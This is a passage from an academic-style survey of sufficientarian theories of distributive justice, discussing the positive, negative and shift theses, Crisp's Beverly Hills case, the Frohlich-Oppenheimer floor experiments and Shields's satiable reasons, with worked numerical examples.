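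Sufficientarians care about how well people's lives go, so they have no good reason to apply their principle only to income and treat poverty as more urgent than illness. Widerquist thinks followers of Rawls could plausibly do something like this, because they can present their principle as a rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation. Sufficientarians could instead have two thresholds, an option both Casal and Benbaji have considered, with strong priority for people below the lower one and no concern for benefits above the higher one. But then the higher threshold becomes the maximum, and between the two, enough trivial benefits could outweigh a serious shortfall, which lexical priority was meant to prevent.

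Sufficientarians could instead accept the conclusion. Widerquist says that anyone who really thinks consumption above the threshold is inconsequential should be willing to give it up. In practice, sufficientarians could keep some consumption above the threshold. If doctors and engineers couldn't earn more than enough, they might work less, and fewer sick people would get help. But this would justify luxuries only as a way of financing care.

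Widerquist's second assumption is also less secure than the others. It is true now, and he expects it to remain true as far ahead as we can see. But a much richer society with much better medicine might cure or prevent almost everything that keeps people below the threshold, and then have resources to spare. So lexical priority might be least oppressive in a future in which everyone has enough. To get there, though, people would have to live at the threshold until the last hard case was solved, except where living better helped to solve it.

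### Weaker priority and mixed principles

Knight's own suggestion is "weighted sufficientarianism", which gives benefits below the threshold extra weight but not lexical priority. Suppose the threshold is 100, and a unit above it counts for 1 and a unit below it for k. Two people at 100 then have a total value of 200k, while one person at 200 and one at 99 have 199k + 100. The equal outcome is better only if k is greater than 100. With ten people at 200 instead of one, k would have to be greater than 1,000. The size of benefits and the number of people who get them now make a difference, as they should.

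Knight warns that this doesn't automatically solve the problem. If k is 101, we still have to prefer 100 and 100 to 200 and 99. A lower k avoids this, but sufficientarians would then have to explain why k should be, say, 5 rather than 50. Knight's fuller version also gives priority to the worse off at every level, so it needs a prioritarian weighting, a threshold and a rule for balancing the two. Lexical views need no such rule, which is part of their appeal. Weighted views also have to accept some of the trade-offs that Crisp and Zameska wanted to rule out. Widerquist accepts this, conceding that chocolates for the well off must sometimes come before pain relief.

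Sufficiency can also be one principle among several. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but not replace them. She suggests, for example, "sufficiency-constrained luck egalitarianism". Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from bad luck but accept those that come from people's own choices. Casal's version adds that nobody's choices can justify leaving them with less than enough. Knight objects that this still puts sufficiency first, so it would give the sinners 200 and the saints 100 in his third case. He would balance sufficiency against total benefits, priority for the worse off and responsibility, with no absolute ranking among the four.

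### Groups that chose a floor

A simpler mixed principle is to maximise average income as long as nobody falls below a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, found that groups of students overwhelmingly preferred it to the alternatives. They wanted to test a disagreement between Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi about what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Harsanyi expected them to maximise average utility, and Rawls to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle.

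The students worked in groups of five. In the basic version, they first read about four principles and had to pass a test on them: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, maximising the average with a floor, and maximising the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Each student then made four practice choices and drew an income class at random, earning $1 for every $10,000 of income. Next, each group discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree unanimously on one in a secret ballot. The principle determined which income distributions the group could get, and each student received an income at random.

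In one of the sample problems, the principles select different distributions. If all income classes are the same size, the first distribution has the highest average, $21,600, and a lowest income of $12,000. Another has the highest minimum, $15,000, but an average of only $18,200. A floor of $14,000 selects a third, with an average of $21,200.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income, ten chose to maximise the average, and about three in four chose to maximise the average with a floor under incomes. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey had already found the same preference in the first experiments, described in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). To test whether the result was robust, the researchers raised the stakes on paper, framed one version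 as losses from a $40 credit, and used instructions that never mentioned justice, among other changes. The only groups that failed to agree were seven in Poland, where the researchers had cut off discussion after five minutes.

The groups disagreed more about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between $10,269 and $11,272 at the three North American sites, just above the hypothetical poverty line of $10,000, but $19,733 in Poland.

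Later researchers tried different designs. Teng, Wang and Yang imposed a heavy penalty for losing primary goods, following a reading of Rawls on which people would choose the difference principle because such a loss would be so bad for them. *Decisions behind the veil* adds a principle of fair equality of opportunity to the options and reports wide support for that principle and for utilitarianism.

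The original results do at least show that many people care about a minimum and also about what happens above it. One student wanted to make sure that "everyone at least has the basic things. After that I don't really care." But the experiments are weak evidence for sufficientarianism. The students might end up with the lowest income themselves, so a selfish person who disliked risk would also want a floor. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compares this to insuring a house against fire. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) tries to separate concern for others from dislike of risk by giving people an investment choice with the same risks to their own wealth. It found that people's social preferences were independent of their attitudes to risk. This suggests that such choices needn't be a way of insuring oneself,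 but it doesn't show what motivated the students in the earlier experiments.

The students also chose incomes, not levels of well-being, so a utilitarian who thinks that money does more for poor people could support a floor too. The rule doesn't show that they gave the minimum lexical priority either. The floor comes first once a group has set it, but the students had already traded it against other goods when they chose its height, since many of them worried that a high floor would weaken incentives to work.

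### A thesis for almost everyone

It isn't surprising that a floor is popular, because people can support one for many different reasons. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, call the positive thesis rather uncontroversial and note that many non-sufficientarians accept some form of it. Prioritarians and egalitarians have their own reasons to favour Ann at 40 over Ben at 120. Even a utilitarian thinks raising Ann to 100 would matter a great deal, although no more than an equal gain for Ben.

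Sufficientarians can distinguish their view by strengthening the positive thesis to say that crossing the threshold matters more than any gain below it, or that any shortfall matters more than any benefit above it. But the inverted priority and excessiveness objections damage these versions most. If the threshold only marks a region where benefits matter especially, a prioritarian can agree that they do but deny that the threshold is the reason. A distinctive sufficientarianism therefore needs a second claim, about what changes once people have enough. Frankfurt claimed that equality and priority no longer matter at that point.

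## The negative thesis and the upper-limit objection

Casal's negative thesis, as quoted by Shields, "denies the relevance of certain additional distributive requirements". She means egalitarian and prioritarian requirements, which on this thesis stop applying, at least above some critical threshold. Timmer (2021) states the thesis more broadly, as the claim that no further distributive criteria apply once people have enough.

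The thesis has two readings, and they differ greatly in what they say about gains above the threshold. On the distributive reading, it no longer matters how further benefits are shared out, but it may still matter how large they are. On the zero-weight reading, benefits to people who already have enough have no moral weight at all. Suppose the threshold is 100 and we can choose between two outcomes:

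| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 200 | 320 |
| B | 140 | 300 | 440 |

Ann and Ben are both better off in B. Someone who accepts the distributive reading can say that B is better because its total is 120 units larger. On the zero-weight reading, B is no better than A, and we would have no moral reason to bring it about even if doing so required no sacrifice. But the distributive reading also has the surprising implication that an outcome with Ann at 101 and Ben at 339 would be no worse than B, because the total would still be 440.

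Only the zero-weight reading implies that a future in which everyone has enough is as good as any other. On the distributive reading, a future in which everyone is at 10,000 can be vastly better than one in which everyone is at 100.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, accepts the distributive reading. He writes that among people who are well enough off "only utilities matter", and he calls utilitarianism above the threshold one plausible view. Frankfurt, writing about money, also denied only that comparisons matter and accepted that more money can improve a contented person's life. On their own, the headcount and total-shortfall views come closest to the zero-weight reading, because they rank all outcomes in which everyone has enough as equally good. Axelsen and Nielsen hold that justice requires nothing more once everyone has enough. Further gains then have no weight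 in justice, though they could still make the world better.

Under lexical priority, a benefit above the threshold can never outweigh a shortfall below it, but it may still count for a lot when there is no shortfall to relieve. This view is easy to mistake for the zero-weight reading when one reads Widerquist's claim that sufficientarians ask us to give no weight at all to small benefits above the threshold if the alternative is to relieve suffering below it.

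### Envy, chocolates and fine wine

Crisp defends the thesis by first arguing against equality and priority, and then explaining why we sometimes favour the worse off anyway.

He begins with the Levelling Down Objection. He thinks it persuades us because we accept what he calls the welfarist restriction, which is roughly that, if the same people exist in two outcomes, a feature that makes some of them undeservedly worse off can't count in favour of an outcome unless it makes somebody else better off.

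Egalitarians could reply that inequality is unfair, and that unfairness is bad even when it is bad for nobody. Crisp suspects that this idea of fairness grew out of envy. An envious person wants others to lose what he lacks. If he also sympathises with other people, he may come to feel angry whenever anyone does better than anyone else. Crisp calls this a mere hypothesis and claims only that it casts some doubt on fairness. *Why not More Equality?* gives the obvious answer that a judgment can be right even if it comes from an inappropriate attitude. Compassion presumably has natural origins too, and Crisp doesn't think they discredit it.

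His more elaborate argument against priority uses a scale of well-being on which 101 is the best possible life, so its numbers don't match a threshold of 100. Raising someone from 1 to 2 has a moral weight of 100, raising them from 2 to 3 has a weight of 99, and so on down to a weight of 1 for the last step, from 100 to 101.

Now suppose that ten people are at 1 and 15,000 people are at 98. We can either relieve the pain of the ten, raising each of them to 51, or give each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate, raising each of them to 99. The weights for a rise from 1 to 51 add up to 3,775, so relieving the pain of all ten is worth 37,750. Each chocolate is worth 3, so all 15,000 are worth 45,000. The prioritarian therefore has to hand out the chocolates. Other weights would only change how many well-off people are needed for the chocolates to outweigh the pain relief.

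Prioritarians could avoid this by letting the number of people who benefit count for less the better off those people are. With a steep enough discount, the chocolates would never add up to 37,750. Crisp's Beverly Hills case is an objection to this repair. We have some fine wine that we can give to one of two groups:

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 80 | 90 |
| The Rich get Lafite 1982 | 82 | 90 |
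| The Super-rich get Latour 1982 | 80 | 92 |

On Crisp's scale the two steps from 80 to 82 have weights of 21 and 20, so giving wine to the ten Rich people is worth 410. (Crisp prints 390, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) He supposes that the discount for numbers brings the value of giving it to the 10,000 Super-rich below that. We would then have to give the wine to ten people who are very well off instead of 10,000 who are slightly better off, which seems absurd. Crisp concludes that priority disappears once people reach a certain level. Even if the groups were the same size, he thinks, there would be no reason to favour the Rich.

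The version with 10,000 Super-rich is an objection only to the discount. Without the discount, their wine is worth 21 × 10,000 = 210,000, and an ordinary prioritarian would give it to them. So the negative thesis has to rest on the version with equal groups. There, Crisp's weights make the benefit to the Rich worth almost twice as much, 410 against 210, which seems too much. But prioritarians don't have to use those weights. If weight is inversely proportional to a person's level, a unit at 80 counts for only an eighth more than a unit at 90. It is hard to believe that our intuitions about wine are precise enough to distinguish a difference that small from no difference at all.

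Temkin, in *Egalitarianism Defended*, argues that egalitarians needn't accommodate the intuitions about Beverly Hills, because there are good reasons to reject them. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, complains that Temkin treats the case as if it could happen in our world, when its purpose is to isolate the relevant factors. He also insists that the numbers stand for well-being. This is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the example look badly chosen, because "Beverly Hills" makes us picture millionaires, whose lives a case of wine would barely improve. Crisp tells readers who find wine trivial to think of some other good, but it isn't obvious that they would still be indifferent if the good were, say, two more healthy years of life. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, also tests how the intuitions change under three specifications of the case, and then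 proposes a view with two thresholds.

### What a compassionate spectator would want

If neither equality nor priority matters in itself, Crisp needs another explanation of why we should help people who are badly off. He borrows the impartial spectator from Adam Smith, who thought we judge our own conduct by imagining how a fair observer would see it. Utilitarians can describe their theory as the view of a benevolent spectator, who cares equally about every unit of well-being. Crisp thinks a virtuous spectator would also be compassionate, and so would care more about people the worse off they are. But compassion is a response to someone lacking something. Crisp argues that it ends when a being's life is sufficiently good, and that this gives us a threshold that isn't arbitrary.

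This is Crisp's basis for giving absolute priority to non-trivial benefits below the threshold, and for giving nobody priority above it.

Someone might object that we feel compassion for a person with a severe headache even if she is otherwise very well off. Crisp answers that by "compassion" he means a theoretical version of the ordinary virtue, which consists in giving special weight to the interests of the badly off. The spectator would still give this person a painkiller, but out of benevolence. This answer is consistent, but it means compassion stops at the threshold partly by definition.

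Crisp takes into account the suffering of people whose lives are good overall. In one of his cases, Rich has had a life at 100 but is now dying painfully at 5. We can buy pain relief that would raise her to 25 for her last few days, or use the money to raise Poor from 30 to 31 for the rest of Poor's life. Crisp thinks compassion favours Rich. In another case, Rich is at 10 today because of a very bad headache, Poor is always at 10, and a cinema ticket would raise either of them by one unit. Here he thinks compassion favours Poor. He concludes that both whole lives and how people are doing now matter. So "everyone has enough" is more demanding than it sounds, because a person with a wonderful life can fall below the threshold while she is in agony.

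Even if compassion runs out at the threshold, this shows only that compassion gives us no reason to favour the worse off above it, whereas the negative thesis requires that nothing does. Crisp accepts that compassion has no implications for what should happen above the threshold, and that a different spectator, such as a "tough-minded" one, would support different principles. A spectator with a sense of fairness might still object to how the wine is shared out. Crisp says that we can't just stipulate that the spectator is just, because what justice requires is what we want to find out. That seems right, but for the same reason we can't assume that the spectator has no concern for fairness. So the case against fairness has to rest on the story about envy, the levelling-down objection and our reaction to Beverly Hills.

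In *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, a defence of Frankfurt's view, Benbaji states the negative thesis as the claim that most facts of the form "x is worse off than y" have no moral significance. Prioritarians disagree, because they think we should give x at least some priority whenever x is worse off than y. In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, Benbaji describes the basic idea of sufficiency as a privileged level of well-being, such that x has some priority if x is below it and y is above it. This is presumably why he says "most" and not "all".

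One convincing counterexample, such as a pair made up of one of the Rich and one of the Super-rich, would refute the prioritarian claim that the worse-off person always has priority. But it wouldn't establish the negative thesis, which covers every pair above the threshold, including a person at 101 and a person at a million. Benbaji therefore also has to show that a privileged level exists, and he argues in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* that it does.

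### The upper-limit objection

Shields's name for views that include the negative thesis is "upper limit sufficientarianism", and he rejects them. The objection runs as follows:

1. If the negative thesis is true, then once everyone has enough, facts about who gets how much give us no reason to prefer one distribution of further benefits or burdens to another.
2. Some distributions among people who all have enough are worse or less just than others because of who gets how much.
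3. So the negative thesis is false.

The first premise restates the thesis, so the argument depends on whether there are convincing examples to support the second. Casal's example is the gap between the super-rich and people who have barely enough. Suppose Ann is at 101 and Ben is at 10,000, and we can give 50 more units to either. The negative thesis gives us no reason to choose Ann.

Shields's complaint, as *Why not More Equality?* quotes it, is that such views cannot condemn "huge inequalities between those who have secured enough", nor some regressive policies, which demand more from the worse off than from the better off. We can illustrate a regressive policy with a tax that has to raise 40 units (the figures are not Shields's):

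| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 150 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Ann pays 30, Ben pays 10 | 120 | 990 | 1,110 |
| Ann pays 10, Ben pays 30 | 140 | 970 | 1,110 |

Nobody falls below 100 and the totals are the same, so neither reading of the negative thesis gives us a reason to prefer that Ben pay more. If collecting from Ben wasted one extra unit, a sufficientarian who maximises the total above the threshold would have to prefer the tax that takes three times as much from Ann.

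This is less damaging in practice than it looks. Actual taxes take money, and Ann would probably miss thirty dollars more than Ben would. Someone who accepts the distributive reading and cares about total well-being can object to most regressive taxes because they reduce well-being more than necessary. Someone who accepts the zero-weight reading can't make this objection. But the table measures well-being, so a loss of 30 is as bad for Ann as it would be for Ben. The only complaint left is that the larger burden falls on the person who has less, and the negative thesis rules out that complaint on either reading.

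Casal also makes a more modest point, which Deveaux (2017) quotes with approval in *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*. Casal says that Frankfurt's position fails to establish that it doesn't matter how unequally additional resources are distributed when everyone has enough. Having enough could be extremely important without being the only important thing. Casal can make this point without convincing anyone that the tax on Ann is unfair, because Frankfurt's arguments leave the question open. His best cases are about people who lack something they need. Crisp does argue directly that priority stops once people have enough, so the objection to him has to rely on cases like Ann's.

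Casal's case and Crisp's prompt opposite intuitions, although everyone in both is supposed to have enough. The difference may be that the Rich in Beverly Hills are at 80 out of a possible 101, whereas Ann at 101 is barely above a threshold that Ben far exceeds. Prioritarians would expect us to react differently to the two cases, because they think the claims of the worse off get weaker as they become better off. Sufficientarians can say instead that if we still care about the gap between Ann and Ben, we have set the threshold too low.

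### Raising the threshold

If the threshold is high enough, everyone above it would be like the residents of Beverly Hills. Crisp suggests that nobody needs more than about eighty very good years on Earth, and that even less would probably do. But he also imagines a spectator who knows that the universe contains trillions of beings whose lives are much better than the best lives on Earth. He wonders whether this spectator would set the threshold for compassion much higher, and finds it hard to know how to answer such questions.

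If 100 stands for a life of the kind Crisp describes, the gap between Ann at 101 and Ben at 10,000 seems less troubling, because Ann has had eighty excellent years. But the tax still looks unfair. Ann at 150 may be living better than anyone alive today, and she can still ask why she has to give up three times as much as Ben, who is doing far better. Raising the threshold seems to help more with large gaps than with unfair burdens.

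Casal points out that the higher the threshold, the less plausible it is that bringing people up to it is especially important. If the threshold is low, helping people reach it is clearly urgent, but inequalities above it are hard to ignore.

Huseby could avoid choosing, because he sets two thresholds, one for survival and one for contentment, and inequality stops mattering only above the higher one. If Ann had just enough to survive while Ben was rich and content, she would have absolute priority over him, so Huseby can deal with the most shocking version of Casal's case.

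The tax is again more difficult, because it doesn't concern a claim to additional resources. Axelsen and Nielsen accept in their later paper, *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, that being content seems to weaken such a claim. But a contented person can accept that nobody owes her anything further and still object to paying more than her share, even if she would be content afterwards. Huseby could reply that a larger share isn't worth complaining about if it leaves her content. But her having a reason not to complain wouldn't obviously give us a reason to impose the tax on her.

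### Inequality that puts people under pressure

Axelsen and Nielsen keep the negative thesis but let inequality matter indirectly. They define sufficiency as freedom from duress, meaning "the freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life". On their view, justice concerns only people's opportunities in these areas. Each area has its own threshold, and how much a person needs to reach it depends on how the goods in that area work.

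*Capabilitarian Sufficiency* divides the central capabilities into three kinds: those that meet physical needs, such as nourishment and shelter; those that people need to think and choose for themselves; and those that people need to live in a society, such as political freedom and adequate social status. More of one can't make up for a lack of another, so good healthcare doesn't compensate someone for losing the right to vote.

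Social status is a positional good, which means that its worth to a person depends on how much of it others have, whereas what others have makes little direct difference to whether a meal is nourishing. If Ben's wealth lets him dominate Ann or leaves her with a low status, then Ann doesn't have enough in that area, however comfortable she is. A sufficientarian can therefore object to the gap between them, but only because it creates an insufficiency.

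Some evidence suggests that inequality affects people who are not poor. Deveaux describes the Whitehall studies, the first of which began in 1967 and followed more than 18,000 British civil servants. None of the men were poor, but those in the lower grades had three times as much heart disease as those in the highest grade. Factors such as smoking and obesity accounted for only about a third of the variance in deaths from heart disease. The researchers blamed the stress of having low status and little control over one's work. A later study of more than 10,000 civil servants, including women, also found that low job status predicted heart disease.

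These findings are correlations, and the studies compare ranks in a workplace, so they don't show what would happen if incomes became more equal. Sufficientarians might also say that the harm comes from status and working conditions. Deveaux thinks it is disingenuous to separate these sharply from income inequality, because they are such lasting features of it in capitalist countries.

The evidence is most awkward for a sufficientarian who measures "enough" in money, because the civil servants had enough money and the hierarchy apparently still made them ill. It fits Axelsen and Nielsen's account quite well, since a man whose job gives him heart disease may no longer have enough health. It also doesn't refute Frankfurt, who denied only that inequality is bad in itself. Deveaux recognises this, but argues that if large inequalities reliably do such harm, sufficientarians may have to treat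 them as bad in practice.

But if Ann and Ben are both free from duress before and after the tax, Axelsen and Nielsen have no objection to taking more from Ann. They could reply that this case is unrealistic, since a state that taxed people like this would probably also give them a low status. Whether it would depends on the facts, however, and the objection was that the tax seems unfair even if nobody suffers in any other way.

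### Appealing to other values

Perhaps we object to these cases because of other values, not because of how benefits are distributed. We may dislike the gap between Ann and Ben because we assume that Ben can buy elections, that he got his fortune unfairly, or that Ann has to defer to him.

We can test this by removing these features, as Parfit did with his divided world. Suppose Ann's people are all at 110 and Ben's are all at 10,000, neither group knows the other exists, and nobody has done anything wrong. Many people would probably find the inequality much less objectionable. They might still wish that Ann's people were better off, but a sufficientarian who accepts the distributive reading can share that wish, since gains to Ann's people would increase the total. So the reply has some force against Casal's case.

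We can't isolate the tax in the same way, because somebody has to impose it. A sufficientarian might say that a state which takes more from Ann fails to treat its citizens with equal concern, and that equal concern is not a distributive principle. But if equal concern requires the state to put larger burdens on people who are better off, then it is a distributive requirement that applies among people who have enough, and the negative thesis denies that there are any. If it requires only impartial procedures, then a regressive tax that everyone had a fair chance to vote against doesn't violate it.

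One of Crisp's own examples suggests that the problem isn't confined to politics. Anya has had a miserable childhood and Bikhu a wonderful one, through no doing of their own, and we can give one of them a holiday in Disneyland. Crisp agrees that there is a case for choosing Anya even if Bikhu would enjoy it just as much. He says this is because people's relative positions may be relevant when we distribute a good, although inequality isn't bad in itself. Now suppose that Anya's childhood has been good, comfortably above any plausible threshold, and Bikhu's has still been wonderful. Giving the holiday to Anya still seems at least slightly better, though no question of power, status or desert arises. On Crisp's view, we have no reason to favour her.

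People who are happy to toss the coin can keep the negative thesis, but for everyone else it is too strong. It is easier to believe about the value of two separate worlds than about what a state may do to its citizens. Shields gives it up and looks for a weaker claim that would still make the threshold special.

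## The shift thesis: how the weight of reasons changes at the threshold

In 2012, Shields argued that the nature of our reasons for benefiting people shifts once they have enough, and called this the "overlooked grain of truth" in sufficientarianism. He developed the idea in his book *Just Enough* (2016). He keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative thesis with the shift thesis, according to which the marginal weight of our reasons for benefiting people has a "discontinuity in the rate of change" at the point where they have enough.

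According to the *Introduction* (2017) to a journal symposium on the book, Shields thinks that earlier sufficientarians all accepted either the negative thesis or the headcount view. Both face objections he considers decisive, and the obvious repairs would make sufficientarianism indistinguishable from its rivals. So he needs a claim weaker than the negative thesis that prioritarians still reject. In *Reply to Critics* (2017), Shields says that "a change in the nature of our reasons" is only shorthand, and that the technical wording is what separates his view from prioritarianism.

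### Drops, bends and smooth curves

Let g(x) be the moral value of a person's being at level x. The marginal weight g′(x) is how much value one more unit adds, and g″(x) is the rate at which that weight changes as the person becomes better off. Shields's thesis is that g″ is discontinuous at the threshold, which could happen in several ways.

The simplest is a sudden drop in weight. Suppose each unit counts for 10 below 100 and for 1 above it:

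- g(x) = 10x, if x is at most 100
- g(x) = 1,000 + (x − 100), if x is above 100

Here g″ is zero on both sides of the threshold, where the weight is constant, and undefined at 100, where the weight jumps. The value is still continuous at 100. A person at 99.9 contributes 999 and a person at 100.1 contributes 1,000.1.

The wording also allows a much less dramatic change. Suppose the weight of a unit, g′, is 100/x up to the threshold of 100 and stays at 1 from then on. The weight doesn't drop at the threshold, because it has already fallen to 1 by then. But it is falling by about 0.01 per unit just below 100 and isn't falling at all just above it, so g″ jumps from −0.01 to 0 and g′ has a kink. The shift thesis strictly requires only this kink.

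A smooth prioritarian might use the weight 100/x at every level. The weight then falls at the same rate just below and just above 100, and g″ is continuous. Shields calls such views uniform prioritarianism. He thinks that non-uniform prioritarians, who accept a drop or a kink somewhere, rely on a principle of sufficiency.

The reasons themselves might also change. Perhaps 9 of the 10 points of weight below the threshold come from a special reason to relieve shortfalls, and the remaining point comes from a general reason to make lives better. The special reason runs out at 100. This gives the same curve as before, but it also explains the drop. A change of reasons wouldn't have to change the curve, because another reason with a weight of 9 could take over at exactly 100. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, complains that Shields alternates between a change in weight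 and a change in the reasons. Huseby assumes that the weight has to shift in either case, since otherwise the shift thesis wouldn't apply.

The technical wording excludes a view that Shields would presumably want to include. If we cube a person's shortfall s to measure how bad it is, the weight of a further unit is 3s², which falls to zero at the threshold. The rate at which the weight changes, −6s, also reaches zero there, so g″ has no discontinuity and the view involves no shift under the technical wording. But benefits above the threshold count for nothing on this view, as the negative thesis holds, and Shields says that the negative thesis describes one kind of shift.

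Gustaf Arrhenius has suggested that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, and that Shields's theory is a minimal form of prioritarianism with only one. Huseby finds this plausible. For example, the first ten units might count for 10 each, the next ten for 9.5 each, and so on. Each drop is a discontinuity, and a series of small enough drops can approximate any smooth curve. But a prioritarian has no reason to say that people at one particular level have enough. A sufficientarian has to explain what makes one level special, and can't do so by pointing to the shape of the curve.

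### How much Ben must gain

Suppose again that Ann is at 40 and Ben at 120, and that we can give Ann 20 units or Ben 40. With weights of 10 and 1, Ann's gain is worth 200 and Ben's is worth 40, so we should help Ann. Ben's gain would outweigh hers only if it were more than 200 units, which would take him above 320. If we could bring Ann up to 100, her gain would be worth 600, and Ben would have to gain more than 600 units to outweigh it.

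| How weight changes | Weight at 40 | At 99 | At 101 | At 200 | Gain to Ben that would outweigh 20 units for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from 10 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | More than 200 |
| Kink: 100/x, then 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 1 | 1 | More than about 41 |
| Smooth: 100/x throughout | 2.5 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 | More than 60 |

With the kink, Ben's 40 units almost outweigh Ann's 20. The smooth prioritarian favours Ann more clearly, because each further unit counts for less as Ben gets better off. So someone who accepts the shift thesis can give more weight to benefits above the threshold than a prioritarian does.

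Shields's two theses do not require the weight above the threshold to be 1. If it were 9, Ben would need only about 22 units to outweigh Ann's gain, so the 40 units on offer should go to him. If it were 0.001, he would need more than 200,000. The shift thesis is true in both cases. Huseby takes Shields to mean that benefits below the threshold matter "disproportionately more", but this goes beyond Shields's wording. The claim that further gains have little weight once people have enough needs a separate argument. Even at a weight as low as 1, a gain of 1,000 units above the threshold counts for as much as raising someone from 0 to 100.

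### Reasons that run out

Shields appeals to satiable reasons to explain why a shift should happen. He takes the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls a principle satiable if people can fully meet its demands. If you need money for a bus ticket, that need gives you no reason to want more than the fare. Utilitarianism isn't satiable, because there could always be more utility.

When a satiable reason to benefit someone runs out, other reasons to benefit them may remain. But if the satiable reason loses its weight abruptly, the total weight of the reasons also drops abruptly, however many of the others decline smoothly. So Shields needs only one such reason to establish a shift.

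His main example is autonomy, the ideal of living by one's own authentic judgments. He argues that we have an interest in the social conditions of freedom, under which our beliefs and actions count as freely chosen. Mills (2017), in *On the Limits of the Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, says this requires citizens to be well informed, able to give reasons for their views, and disposed to exchange reasons with others in public deliberation. Someone who meets these conditions might still benefit from more options, but the reason to provide them would be her welfare and no longer her freedom.

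Shields uses the principle to defend compulsory schooling against traditional communities that want to withdraw their children. He accepts that the children may be on a path to flourishing, but thinks freedom also matters a great deal. This makes it hard to turn his threshold of autonomy into a threshold of well-being. If one person can flourish at a well-being level of 500 without enough autonomy, while another has enough autonomy at 50, then the reason to secure autonomy is satisfied at different levels of well-being for different people, so it doesn't support a shift at 100 for everyone.

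Shields also thinks that a shift can occur where two insatiable reasons cross. One reason gives every further unit a weight of 5, while the other starts out weightier but diminishes, so at some point the constant reason becomes decisive. The kink in the table arises in the same way, where a diminishing weight of 100/x crosses a constant weight of 1 at x = 100. But the curve has a kink only if the weightier reason alone determines the total. If the two weights add up, the total is 100/x + 1, which has no kink. Reasons for giving someone the same benefit often do add up, as when a medicine both relieves pain and allows the patient to work.

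The idea is more convincing when the reasons conflict. In *Just Enough*, Shields asks when a parent is good enough to keep the right to raise a child whom somebody else would raise better. He answers that she may fall short of the best alternative by no more than the significance of her own interest in being a parent. Suppose, using figures that are not Shields's, that this interest is worth 10 units and the best alternative upbringing is worth 90 to the child after subtracting the harm of separation. Then the parent is good enough if she provides at least 80. If a better alternative worth 95 appears, she has to provide 85. So "good enough" here depends on what else is available, unlike the amount of medicine a patient needs to survive.

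### Enough autonomy

Huseby doubts that autonomy is satiable. A person can be completely free from coercion, but she could always have more options or be better at deliberating. At some very high level, further options might make no practical difference to her life, but then more autonomy would do her no good, and we would be back with an upper limit. Huseby compares this to someone who is perfectly nourished. Even if extra vitamin D gave him a tan, it wouldn't make him better nourished.

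Shields concedes that his view would be vulnerable if nobody could have more than sufficient autonomy. He replies that autonomy is satiable only with respect to the conditions of freedom. Once we have enough autonomy to be free, we can still get more, and we may want more to be happy. He doesn't say exactly how much is sufficient, and thinks a moral principle can be true even if it is vague.

In one of his examples, a house buyer can choose freely without knowing the risks, as long as she knows how to find out about them. Huseby objects that if she only has to call a surveyor, it is up to her whether to become fully informed, and nobody has a distributive reason to give her anything more. Our reasons would then have disappeared rather than changed. This seems right about the house buyer, but finding things out can cost more than that. Someone who knows how to train for a different career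 may still need help paying for the course.

Huseby also asks whether sufficient autonomy is only a means to the conditions of freedom, in which case it wouldn't satisfy the positive thesis. Shields answers that sufficient autonomy is part of those conditions, and that nothing else could take its place.

Mills thinks Shields's principle protects too little. Suppose Mills decides to spend the afternoon writing a philosophy article. A neighbour could stop him by snatching his notes or tricking him into going for a walk, and the principle protects him against both. But Mills could also deceive himself into putting the work off, or lose his pen, and he thinks these can threaten autonomy too. Shields replies that people who are used to deliberating with others will avoid some kinds of self-deception, and that other kinds may not be a concern of justice. In any case, Shields only has to show that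 one shift exists, so the principle needn't cover every threat.

Mills also objects that prioritarians could explain the value of autonomy without a threshold. If autonomy is part of what makes a life go well, we could measure it by its contribution to well-being and give priority to people who have less. Shields answers that we could have both these reasons and the satiable one. This is a good reply, because a smoothly declining reason can't cancel a sudden drop in another. But it assumes that the satiable reason exists, and a prioritarian who thinks well-being explains everything we care about in autonomy will deny that.

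### What applies above the threshold

The upper-limit objection was that the negative thesis gives us no reason to object when a tax takes more from Ann than from Ben, if both have enough. Shields can avoid this because he doesn't deny that distribution matters above the threshold. But the shift thesis doesn't imply that the tax is unfair either. With a constant weight of 1 above 100, taking 30 units from Ann and 10 from Ben lowers the weighted total by 40, and so does taking 10 from Ann and 30 from Ben. The function with weights of 10 and 1 is consistent with the negative thesis on its distributive reading.

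To object to the tax, we need another principle above the threshold. Suppose we keep the weight of 10 below 100 and use the prioritarian weight of 100/x above it. Ann starts at 150 and Ben at 1,000. If Ann pays 30 and Ben pays 10, the loss of value is about 23.3. If Ben pays 30 and Ann pays 10, the loss is only about 9.9. The weight still drops sharply at 100, from 10 to 1, but now we have a reason to prefer that Ben pay more. An egalitarian principle could also give us such a reason.

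Nielsen (2017), in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift*, sees a further advantage in that sufficientarians no longer need a high threshold to make the inequalities above it seem harmless. They can choose a modest threshold that is urgent to reach.

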